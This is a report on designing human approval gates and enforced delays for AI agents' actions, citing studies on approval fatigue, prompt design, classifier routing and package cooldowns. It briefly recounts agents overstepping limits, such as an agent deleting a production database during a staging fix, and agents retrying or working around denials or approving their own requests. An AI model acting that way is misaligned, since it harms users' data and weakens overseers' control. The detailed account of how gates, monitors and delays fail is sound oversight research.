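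Even within one program, pausing one action for approval may not pause the others. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for approval before an action, and in all five, the agent's other actions could take effect while the person was still deciding. The problem didn't arise in simulated retail tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. A team should still check whether its own software holds every action that needs approval.

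### Tie the approval to one exact action

The gate has to specify the exact action before anyone can approve it. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call, including the tool and its inputs, and runs that saved copy after approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every relevant detail to be settled before approval. A request to "delete some old volumes" would not meet this requirement, because the agent could choose the volumes after the person had agreed.

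Their design gives the approved action a fingerprint, a code that changes if any relevant detail changes. Put simply, the action runs only if every part of this condition holds:

*approved ∧ unchanged ∧ unused ∧ not expired or revoked ∧ still permitted*

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the recipient's bank account changes after a person has approved a payment, the fingerprint no longer matches and the person has to decide again. "Unused" means that one approval can't authorise two payments. Wu and colleagues tested this in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. This small demonstration covered one type of action, so it shows that the rule can work but not that a larger system would implement it correctly.

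If the software sends an approved payment and receives no reply, the money may already have moved, so this case needs separate handling. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) warns against resending the payment just because the outcome is unknown.

Even if the system saves the exact call a person approved, circumstances can change before it runs. Suppose a person approves the deletion of an empty storage volume, but a colleague moves the live database there before the deletion runs. The same call would now delete the database. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system therefore records the approval and evaluates the action again under its current rules before the action can start. Wu and colleagues also require the final check and the action to happen as one indivisible step. This is difficult when another company's server carries out the action, unless that server can refuse a request whose target has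 changed since the approval.

If any of these protections fails, the action that runs may differ from the one the person approved. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a way to detect this afterwards:

*changes observed = actions approved and recorded as carried out*

A change without a matching record suggests that something happened outside the gate. If a record has no matching change, the action failed or the record is false. In simulations, comparing changes with records detected all 21,600 planted faults and raised no false alarms in 5,400 normal runs, but the faults were of the kinds the comparison was designed to detect. Because it checks only the operation and its target, it would miss incorrect text written to the intended file. It would also miss a data leak that changed nothing.

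### Keep the agent from answering for the person

An agent that can write to the approval system may be able to approve its own request. Khan's gate accepts only decisions signed with a secret key, which the company has to keep away from the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out similar rules for the software that runs an agent. Text from web pages or other agents never counts as consent. Each answer carries the number of its request, so a click can't approve a request the person never saw. "Always allow" rules belong in a file that the agent can't change, even through a shell command.

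The agent also must not be able to turn the gate off. Metere rules out any off switch, even one for the operator, because people under pressure would use it. A company that wants an emergency override could reserve it for a person with a separate credential and record every use.

These rules are easier to write than to follow. Joshi built an agent program and checked it against a 30-item checklist that covered much more than approvals. The program met 11 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five.

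### Show the consequence, not the command

The person deciding needs to know what the action will do, what it will affect, how much it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. A poor prompt for deleting a storage volume might look like this:

> Allow this command?
>
> `hostctl volume delete vol-7f3a --yes`
>
> Reason: cleaning up unused staging storage
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

The only readable part is the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. A better prompt for the same deletion would be:

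> Permanently delete the live customer database?
>
> Effect: deletes the volume "customer-data" and the backups stored on it
>
> Target: production. Your request was "fix the login error in staging"
>
> Amount: 212,000 bookings, the latest added two minutes ago
>
> Undo: not possible. The newest separate copy is three months old
>
> Agent's explanation, not checked: "cleaning up unused staging storage"
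>
> Your approval covers this deletion only and expires in 10 minutes. If you don't answer, nothing will be deleted.
>
> Keep the database / Delete the database

The example is invented, but the gate could get most of these facts from the hosting provider, and it should not get them from the agent. Joshi puts the software's own warning before the agent's words because a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends also giving reviewers the agent's reasoning. This reasoning can help them spot a misunderstanding, as long as the prompt labels it as unchecked.

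Sometimes the gate can't determine an action's effect, for instance when a command runs a script. The prompt should then list the effect as unknown. If this happens often, a sandbox is probably a better control than a confirmation.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four designs and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

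| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

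Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It did no better than the log when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People also took about twice as long with it as with the short description, which is reasonable before deleting a database but not before every file edit.

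### How a gate holds an action

Khan's gate is a small program outside the agent, and every action with an outside effect has to be submitted to it. It applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the agent's run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action once, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected it, refuse it again.
4. If it needs approval, hold it.
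5. Otherwise, release it.

The order matters because a late approval must not revive a run that someone has cancelled. The gate adds about a millisecond to each change, and the agent's software must refuse an action if it can't reach the gate. Even a gate this simple needs thorough testing. Randomised tests and formal checks of all possible sequences in a small model found two defects that earlier tests had missed.

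These rules don't limit how long an action can wait. Khan adds a separate timer that rejects the action when time runs out. In a test with a half-second limit, the gate refused the action and also refused a valid approval that arrived later. *Connection Escrow* (2026) does the same for an agent's network connections. When the deadline passes, the system closes the waiting connection and retires its number, so a later approval can't open it. Without a deadline, a manager who approved old requests on Monday could set off a deletion that the agent had requested on Friday.

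### When nobody answers

Silence must never count as approval. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires systems to refuse a deferred action by default when it times out and forbids them from letting it run. Letting an action go ahead unless somebody cancels it is an enforced delay, which gives much weaker protection when nobody is watching.

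Designers disagree about whether a request should expire. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely without a time limit. It recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer, then falling back to a default, usually blocking the action. Joshi objects that a timeout replaces the person's decision, and prefers to keep waiting, perhaps with one reminder. Four of the five agent programs Joshi tested wait indefinitely. Both approaches are safe in that nothing runs without an answer. A deadline seems better when the facts behind a request can change, because an old prompt may no longer describe what the action would do.

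The agent should also learn why its request failed, so that it can report the task as unfinished if nobody answered within ten minutes, or drop the idea if the owner rejected the deletion. Joshi warns that an agent told only "denied" may retry or look for workarounds. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) limits repeated requests by charging the agent's budget a fifth of an action's cost whenever a person rejects it or the request expires.

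An agent can usually continue other work while an action waits for confirmation. Under the AARM specification, actions that depend on the result of the waiting one are held back, and independent actions proceed. An agent waiting to delete a volume could update the documentation, but it couldn't create a replacement that needs the old volume's name. The software has to support such waiting. On one AWS service, a session can end after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer blocks its regular status reports.

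If an agent starts on a schedule at night, nobody may be there to approve its actions. Joshi's rule is that an unattended run should immediately refuse anything that needs approval. The software decides separately for each run whether it is unattended, because a person who wrote to the agent in the morning may have gone home by the evening. The agent can still finish whatever doesn't need approval and leave a list of the rest.

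Whether to wait for a person depends on what the delay costs compared with what the review is likely to save:

*average saving from a review = chance of a mistake × chance the reviewer catches it × loss*

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs €50,000. Each review saves €25 on average. Keeping an unneeded volume overnight probably costs less than that, so the deletion can wait until morning for review. But if the delay keeps five engineers idle for an hour, it costs more than the review saves, and the company needs a faster reviewer or a safer way to carry out the action.

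Refusing an action can also cause harm, for example if an agent needs to restart a failed server at three in the morning. The company can have a second person on call or approve that restart in advance. AWS recommends limiting such standing approvals to a specific command, set of inputs or resource. Permission to restart one named server would meet this condition, unlike permission to run any command during an outage. AWS also recommends making the approvals revocable, and either excluding high-risk actions or requiring regular reconfirmation.

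## Find out what people catch, and ask less often

The example at the end of the last section assumed that a reviewer catches half of the mistakes. The 1,053 people Anthropic tested in 2026 caught about one dangerous command in seven. At that rate, the same review saves €6.80 on average instead of €25, so it justifies only a much shorter wait.

One reason people miss harmful actions is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions. Asking less often should help, but fatigue seems to explain only some of the misses. Which actions a person has to judge and what the prompt shows also matter.

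### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had been changed.

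The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same.

Fatigue could explain the decline, although testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even before the prompts had piled up, so reducing the number of prompts alone would probably have raised the catch rate to about 17% at best.

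The study is large enough that its margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Its setting is a bigger limitation, because the testers had no data of their own at stake. Someone guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. The testers were also paid to work through a session, which may have encouraged them to keep going. And Anthropic was assessing its own product, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The result is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to another company's staff.

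### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence by itself. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if one in 500 were dangerous.

What users do to avoid prompts is more informative. By June 2026, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Avoiding prompts can lead to damage. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had let actions run without approval. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

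People describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

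Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They clearly engage more with plans, but a developer may reject a plan because another design would be better. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people would catch.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks, as Anthropic advises, which could explain some of the difference.

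### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

People did much better in a study that gave them fewer, clearer requests. In August 2026, Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and personal errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

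Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions could run.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model, which asked the person about doubtful actions | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The model allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that were overreach, so people made every decision about overreach in the first two groups. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, and the difference of about six points could easily be chance in groups this small. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

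The standing rules did worse because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it two times out of three. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

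Reading private data is the clearest example. None of the assigned tasks required it, so a "never" rule would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts without stopping any useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan notes that they were setting a rule without knowing which cases it would cover. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much overreach they blocked.

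No real money or data was at stake, and the groups were small. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). Standing rules also blocked less than model-assisted review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave similar results.

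### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The two studies asked people to do quite different things.

| | Anthropic's test | Yan's approval of every action |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people without software backgrounds |
| Main task | Coding | Judging the assistant's requests |
| Number of requests | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Requests they should have refused | 1 | 7 |
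| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description of the action |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

In Yan's study, 39% of the requests were overreach, and someone who has just seen two questionable requests will probably look harder at the next one. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones while concentrating on the code.

The wording probably mattered too. Anyone can understand "Post publicly that you're going traveling", but even a programmer may struggle to understand a shell command. Commercial products tend to use prompts like those in Anthropic's test. In the production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

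The type of action also differed. Overreach isn't always harmful or unwelcome, and 30 of the 34 people who had to approve or block each action themselves let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Without that action, the group's blocking rate rises from 59.6% to about 68%. Users may have been happy with some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures, whereas Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous.

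Hossain and colleagues' prompt experiment, where half of the requests broke the rules, also had catch rates closer to Yan's than to Anthropic's. These studies differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap in catch rates.

A company can use these findings to choose a starting assumption. For shell commands in a long coding session, a catch rate of 10% to 20% is more realistic than 60%. A weekly payment with a clear description is closer to the conditions in Yan's study, though real mistakes will be much rarer than the ones in the study. The company can then measure its own rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing a fake dangerous request that does nothing if someone approves it.

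### Confidence is no substitute for a test

Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing may reveal little, although asking for them would be easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

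The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results (39%). The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but the programmers' confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a programmer missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the required check, but they had difficulty choosing a check that could expose the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Programmers produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

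A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the result is tentative. If it holds, the effect of a warning after an incident would fade quickly.

The programmers also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain part of this, but showing reviewers what they missed seems worth trying. Dissanayake and colleagues studied finished code rather than permission prompts, and real projects are much larger than the tasks in the study. Their study is still a good reason not to take a reviewer's confidence as proof that the review works.

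### How often to check work that can be redone

Some checks exist mainly to save time. If an agent fills a shopping cart and picks the wrong item at the start, the user would rather find out early than after the whole task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that decides how often to ask in such cases. It needs four inputs:

- the chance that the agent performs each step correctly
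- the time a user needs to confirm the result so far
- the time a user needs to inspect each step when looking for an error
- the time the agent needs to redo a step

The model minimises the expected time to finish the whole task correctly. In simplified form, the time from one confirmed step onwards is:

*expected time = time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to redo the work since it) + expected time for the rest of the task*

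The software works backwards from the last step and calculates the best next checkpoint from every position. Frequent checks take more time to confirm but leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error. The chance of an error grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

In one of the study's tasks, the agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps and takes 20 seconds to redo each one. If it makes a mistake in the first step and the user checks only at the end, redoing the work takes 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step cuts this to 80 seconds. If the mistake comes in the last step, the earlier check saves no time.

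Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks at the recommended points reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with a single check at the end. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. The tasks in the comparison contained a planted error, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

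This method doesn't work for irreversible harm. The formula measures an error by the time needed to find it and redo the work, but redoing work can't bring back a database whose only copy was deleted, so there is no correct number of seconds to enter. If a company entered the 20 seconds that the deletion command takes to run, the formula would count the loss of the database as a minor error, like a wrong item in a shopping cart.

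In the model, the user also inspects a step only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the step was irreversible. As the agent becomes more accurate, the model calls for fewer checks, even though a single remaining error could be disastrous. It also assumes that the user always recognises a wrong result, which the other studies contradict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that permanent deletion and privacy breaches do harm beyond lost time, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

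The model is therefore useful for deciding when to review drafts, edits in a staging area and other work that the agent can repeat.

### Which actions should prompt a person

A confirmation prompt is worth the interruption if four conditions hold:

1. The action could cause serious harm before anyone could stop or undo it.
2. The agent sometimes needs to take it, so the company can't simply block it.
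3. It is rare enough for someone to read every request.
4. The reviewer can tell a right request from a wrong one using the facts in the prompt.

In the small company's inventory, paying an invoice (weekly) and publishing data (monthly) meet all four conditions and would produce about 64 prompts a year. Running the project's tests fails the third condition and often the fourth. At 30 test runs a day, asking before each one would add about 7,500 prompts over 250 working days, and the 64 important prompts would make up less than 1% of the total.

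Standing rules can further reduce the number of confirmation requests if they decide some cases in advance. A company that sets every category to "ask" still has to decide each case as it arises. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients and asking about new ones. The software could propose such a rule after several similar approvals, but a person should confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference.

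A refusal should also be able to cover more than one command. One interviewee refused several requests during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the original refusal. A prompt could offer two ways to refuse, one for the command and one for the whole approach. The second works reliably only if the software enforces it as a rule.

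### When to review a plan instead

If an agent is about to take 40 related steps, asking the user to approve the plan once may be more useful than asking about each command. The user can judge whether the agent has understood the goal before it does any work. Zhou and colleagues found that catching an error at this point saves the most time. Claude Code's 39% rejection rate suggests that people are willing to disagree at this stage.

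*Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. It recommends that a plan also state its assumptions, where its information came from, what the agent has decided and how the user can tell whether the result is acceptable. A developer can check an assumption such as "The staging database is separate from the live one" in a minute. More detail about every step may not help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they reviewed long logs of an agent's actions.

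An agent may not follow the plan that a person approved. According to *Waypoint*, some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* assumed that the agent had kept to its plan, so they reviewed the code less closely. At PocketOS, a sensible plan for fixing the staging environment might not have mentioned deleting a storage volume, since the agent turned to that only after a credential error. Plan approval should therefore cover only recoverable steps. Each irreversible action, and each high-risk step that wasn't in the plan, still needs its own prompt showing the exact target.

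### Send only the doubtful actions to a person

For actions whose risk depends on the task, a model can judge each one and ask a person only when it is unsure. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to give one of three answers: execute, ask or refuse. It refuses an action if that is the most likely answer. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities of the other two:

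*run the action without asking if P(execute) ÷ [P(execute) + P(ask)] ≥ threshold*

A higher threshold sends more actions to a person, and the company can change the threshold without retraining the model. The best setting depends on the service. Combined errors were lowest at 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

On 1,436 test actions, the small model asked about 5.1% of those it should have run, and ran 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, had rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. The small model's rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7% on an email service absent from its training. Two language models supplied the correct answers for these tests, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The results therefore measure how well the model reproduces those judgements about when to ask,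 not whether a person would then decide correctly.

Even a 5% rate of unnecessary prompts can cause fatigue. If a coding agent takes 400 harmless actions a day, the model would send someone about 20 unnecessary prompts, or 66 at the rate for the unfamiliar service. The model works better after fixed rules have handled the clear cases. If the inventory already allows 360 of those actions, the remaining 40 would produce about two unnecessary prompts a day, or seven at the higher rate. Actions that the company has marked as irreversible should go straight to a person instead of the model.

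## Delay actions that cannot be undone

Unlike a confirmation prompt, an enforced delay lets the action go ahead if nobody responds. But no one has to read every request, and people can react to evidence that appears only after the agent has asked. A delay suits actions that are usually right, rarely urgent and very harmful when wrong, such as deleting an old storage volume.

A delay doesn't make a mistake less likely. It adds to the harm time, so a response that used to be too slow can succeed:

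*new harm time = delay + original harm time*

If a provider holds a deletion for 48 hours when it would normally become final within a second, the harm time grows more than 170,000-fold, which is more than any company could speed up its response.

There are two ways to build in a delay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes deferring an action until some condition holds from rolling back an effect that has already happened. A mail server that keeps a message in an outbox defers it. A soft delete relies on rollback, because the data disappears from view at once and an undo brings it back. This makes a mistake visible immediately. If a live database vanishes, customers may complain within minutes, whereas a deletion scheduled for Sunday may go unnoticed until then. However, the mistake also causes an outage that lasts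 until someone restores the data.

### Seconds, minutes and days

A delay of a second or two guards against reflexive clicks and keystrokes. Firefox, for example, keeps the buttons in some security dialogs inactive for about a second after the dialog appears, so that a click or keystroke meant for something else can't approve the request. Software that asks people to approve an agent's actions can delay its "Allow" button in the same way. This should prevent accidental approvals, but someone who approves by habit will just wait a second and click.

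A delay of a few minutes gives people time to cancel a message or payment. The undo option in email programs works because the person who can cancel has just pressed "send" and is still looking at the screen. When an agent sends the message, its user may not be watching. A short delay on an agent's messages therefore helps mainly if the software notifies someone at once or a slower automatic check runs during the wait. For instance, OpenAI's 30-minute review of its coding agents would finish in time to stop an action delayed until an hour after the interaction ended.

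Deletions and changes that widen access can usually wait for hours or days. Adding an administrator, raising a spending limit or issuing a broader token deserves a long delay because it can make many later actions possible. Changes that reduce access shouldn't be delayed, since revoking a stolen token has to take effect immediately. A delay of a day or two also gives people outside the agent's conversation, such as a colleague who uses the data or a customer who can't log in, a chance to notice a mistake.

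### How long a delay has to be

For a delay to prevent harm, it has to satisfy this condition:

*delay > time to notice + time to decide + time for the cancellation to take effect + margin*

People can easily underestimate how long a cancellation takes to work, because it may require another step after someone presses "cancel". *ActWithin* (2026) describes CheckIssuing, a service that sends cheques on behalf of companies. After the service cancels a cheque, the recipient can still deposit it unless the bank applies a separate stop. In an audit of the City University of New York, the state comptroller found a duplicate payment of $544. Someone had cashed the original cheque before the stop was in place, and the university never got the money back.

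*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents on a blockchain, calculates a similar interval for collecting a payment. The interval includes the time the operator needs to send the transaction, the time until the blockchain includes it, the time from then until it is final, and an allowance for differences between clocks. A cancellation on a blockchain goes through the same steps. The blockchain determines only how long a transaction takes to become final after it is included, so the operator is responsible for limiting the earlier delays.

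*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much of a delay can be used up by revoking an agent's authority. Alice owns a trading agent on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. If Alice revokes the agent's authority, the revocation takes about 20 blocks, or 4 minutes, to become final.

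Suppose the agent requests a $50,000 trade and Alice revokes its authority five blocks later. Her revocation is final at block 25, well before block 64, so the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, her revocation becomes final only at block 70, and the trade may already have gone through. Her usable window is shorter than the delay:

*64 blocks − 20 blocks = 44 blocks, or about 9 minutes*

The formal proof in the same paper treats any revocation within the 64 blocks as early enough, but the example contradicts this. The example also leaves out most of the time needed to notice a problem, because an automatic alert had already made Alice suspicious of the agent. An owner who learned of the problem from the trade itself would have nine minutes to see a notification, understand it and act. The owner would have even less time on a blockchain that sometimes takes longer than 20 blocks to make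 a transaction final, so the delay needs a margin.

### What different delays would save

The time people take to notice and cancel a mistake varies a lot, so a delay will save some cases and not others. A simple model assumes that someone is equally likely to cancel the action in any given minute, however long it has already been waiting. The cancellation times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of mistakes that people cancel in time is:

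*share saved = 1 − e^(−delay ÷ average time to notice and cancel)*

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements.

| Average time to notice and cancel | 1-minute delay | 15-minute delay | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 hours | 0.1% | 2% | 86% | 98% |

A 15-minute delay gives a team that responds in five minutes on average time to stop almost every harmful action, but a team that averages half a day will stop almost none. The slower team can either lengthen the delay or improve its alerts. To stop 99% of harmful actions, the delay has to be about 4.6 times the average response time, which is 23 minutes for the fast team and 55 hours for the slow one.

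The model overstates how well a delay protects teams that work only office hours. If an agent requests a deletion at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours later, a 48-hour delay has already expired. A company without weekend cover could count the delay in working days instead. The model also assumes that someone eventually notices every mistake. If 30% of mistakes would never be noticed, even a year's delay can stop at most 70% of them.

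A company can use the same arithmetic to judge whether a longer delay is worth the cost. If one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that costs €50,000, as in the earlier review example, the average loss is €50 per deletion. For the team that takes 12 hours on average, a 24-hour delay saves about €43 per deletion, and extending it to 48 hours saves about €6 more. The extra day is worthwhile if it costs less than €6, which is often true of storing an unneeded volume but not of holding up a project.

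### Railway's 48 hours

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour soft delete to the interface the agent had used. Railway explained in *Changelog #0288* that it did so because a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes straight to its next tool call.

Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting backups. Otherwise, an undo would restore the database but not the backups, leaving the customer with no protection against the next mistake.

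The new delay would almost certainly have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane asked for help within ten minutes. He could have undone the deletion himself instead of waiting more than a day for Railway to find a copy. His customers might still have lost access to their bookings until he did so, but probably not for a weekend.

The change may inconvenience some customers. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had relied on the old interface to carry out each request immediately. A script that depends on a deleted volume's space being free straight away may need rewriting. That is a small problem compared with losing a database, and the script's author can plan for it.

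The delay also has a limited scope. Abdelwahab writes that all deletes now wait 48 hours, but Railway's changelog mentions only volumes. A command that drops tables inside a database doesn't delete the volume, so it would presumably take effect at once. The tests in the rebuilt Replit case destroyed their records with this kind of command. A customer can find out what the delay covers by creating a test volume, destroying its contents in each way the agent could, and trying to get them back. The test should also show whether the agent's own credential can end the wait early.

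### Waiting before installing new software

Some of the best data on delays come from software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic tools may install it within minutes. Coding agents install packages too, and a malicious package's code can use any credentials in the agent's environment.

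In September 2025, an attacker obtained the login details of one maintainer on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions were online for roughly two hours. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them without having to recognise the attack.

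*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how often this would work. It reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. It also examined 4,229 malicious versions of npm packages from a public database of security advisories and recorded how soon an advisory appeared.

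| Waiting period | Releases avoided in the 12 incidents | Malicious versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 (88%) | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 90% |

The advisory figures are the more cautious estimate because they include many lesser-known packages. They may be too pessimistic, since a registry can remove a release before anyone writes an advisory. Both columns leave out undiscovered malicious releases, and including them would lower the percentages.

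The exponential model does not fit the advisory figures. If 76% of discoveries came within a day, the model would predict more than 99.9% within a week, but the actual figure is 83%. People seem to find most malicious releases very quickly and the rest very slowly, so the first day of waiting helps far more than the next six. A company that bases its own delay on an average should check whether it also finds most mistakes quickly but a few only after weeks.

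Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) looks at two attacks in which the malicious versions were available for about three and four hours. Waiting 12 hours before installing new versions would have blocked both, but the article calls this an aggressive lower bound and says the usual advice is a week. It also warns that malicious code that does nothing at installation takes longer to find, and that patient attackers may outlast the wait.

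*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects on moral grounds that waiting works only because other people install the new version first, get hacked and raise the alarm, so it would fail if everybody waited. This is partly right, but researchers and automatic scanners can also examine a release before anyone uses it, and GitHub counts on them to do so during the wait. Most other delayed actions get less outside scrutiny. Thousands of strangers have a reason to inspect a popular package, but only the company itself is likely to notice that its agent has scheduled the wrong deletion. The 88% in the table therefore doesn't show how many wrong deletions a one-day delay would prevent.

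Whether a waiting period is enforced can depend on its settings. In version 11 of pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, the default one-day wait still allows a release less than a day old if no older one fits the request. Santos-Grueiro calls this a loose wait. If the user sets the period explicitly, recent versions of pnpm enforce it strictly and refuse the newer release. Whoever sets up an agent's environment should choose the strict form and keep the setting where the agent can't change it.

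Few projects use a delay when they have to opt in. GitHub added an optional delay to Dependabot, its tool for updating packages, in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 (9%) of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted the delay by the end of April 2026. Most of the 135 set one general delay, usually seven days, and very few varied it by type of update. Dependabot now waits at least three days by default, except for security updates, where waiting would leave a known weakness open.

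### Beanstalk: a day's wait before the warning sign

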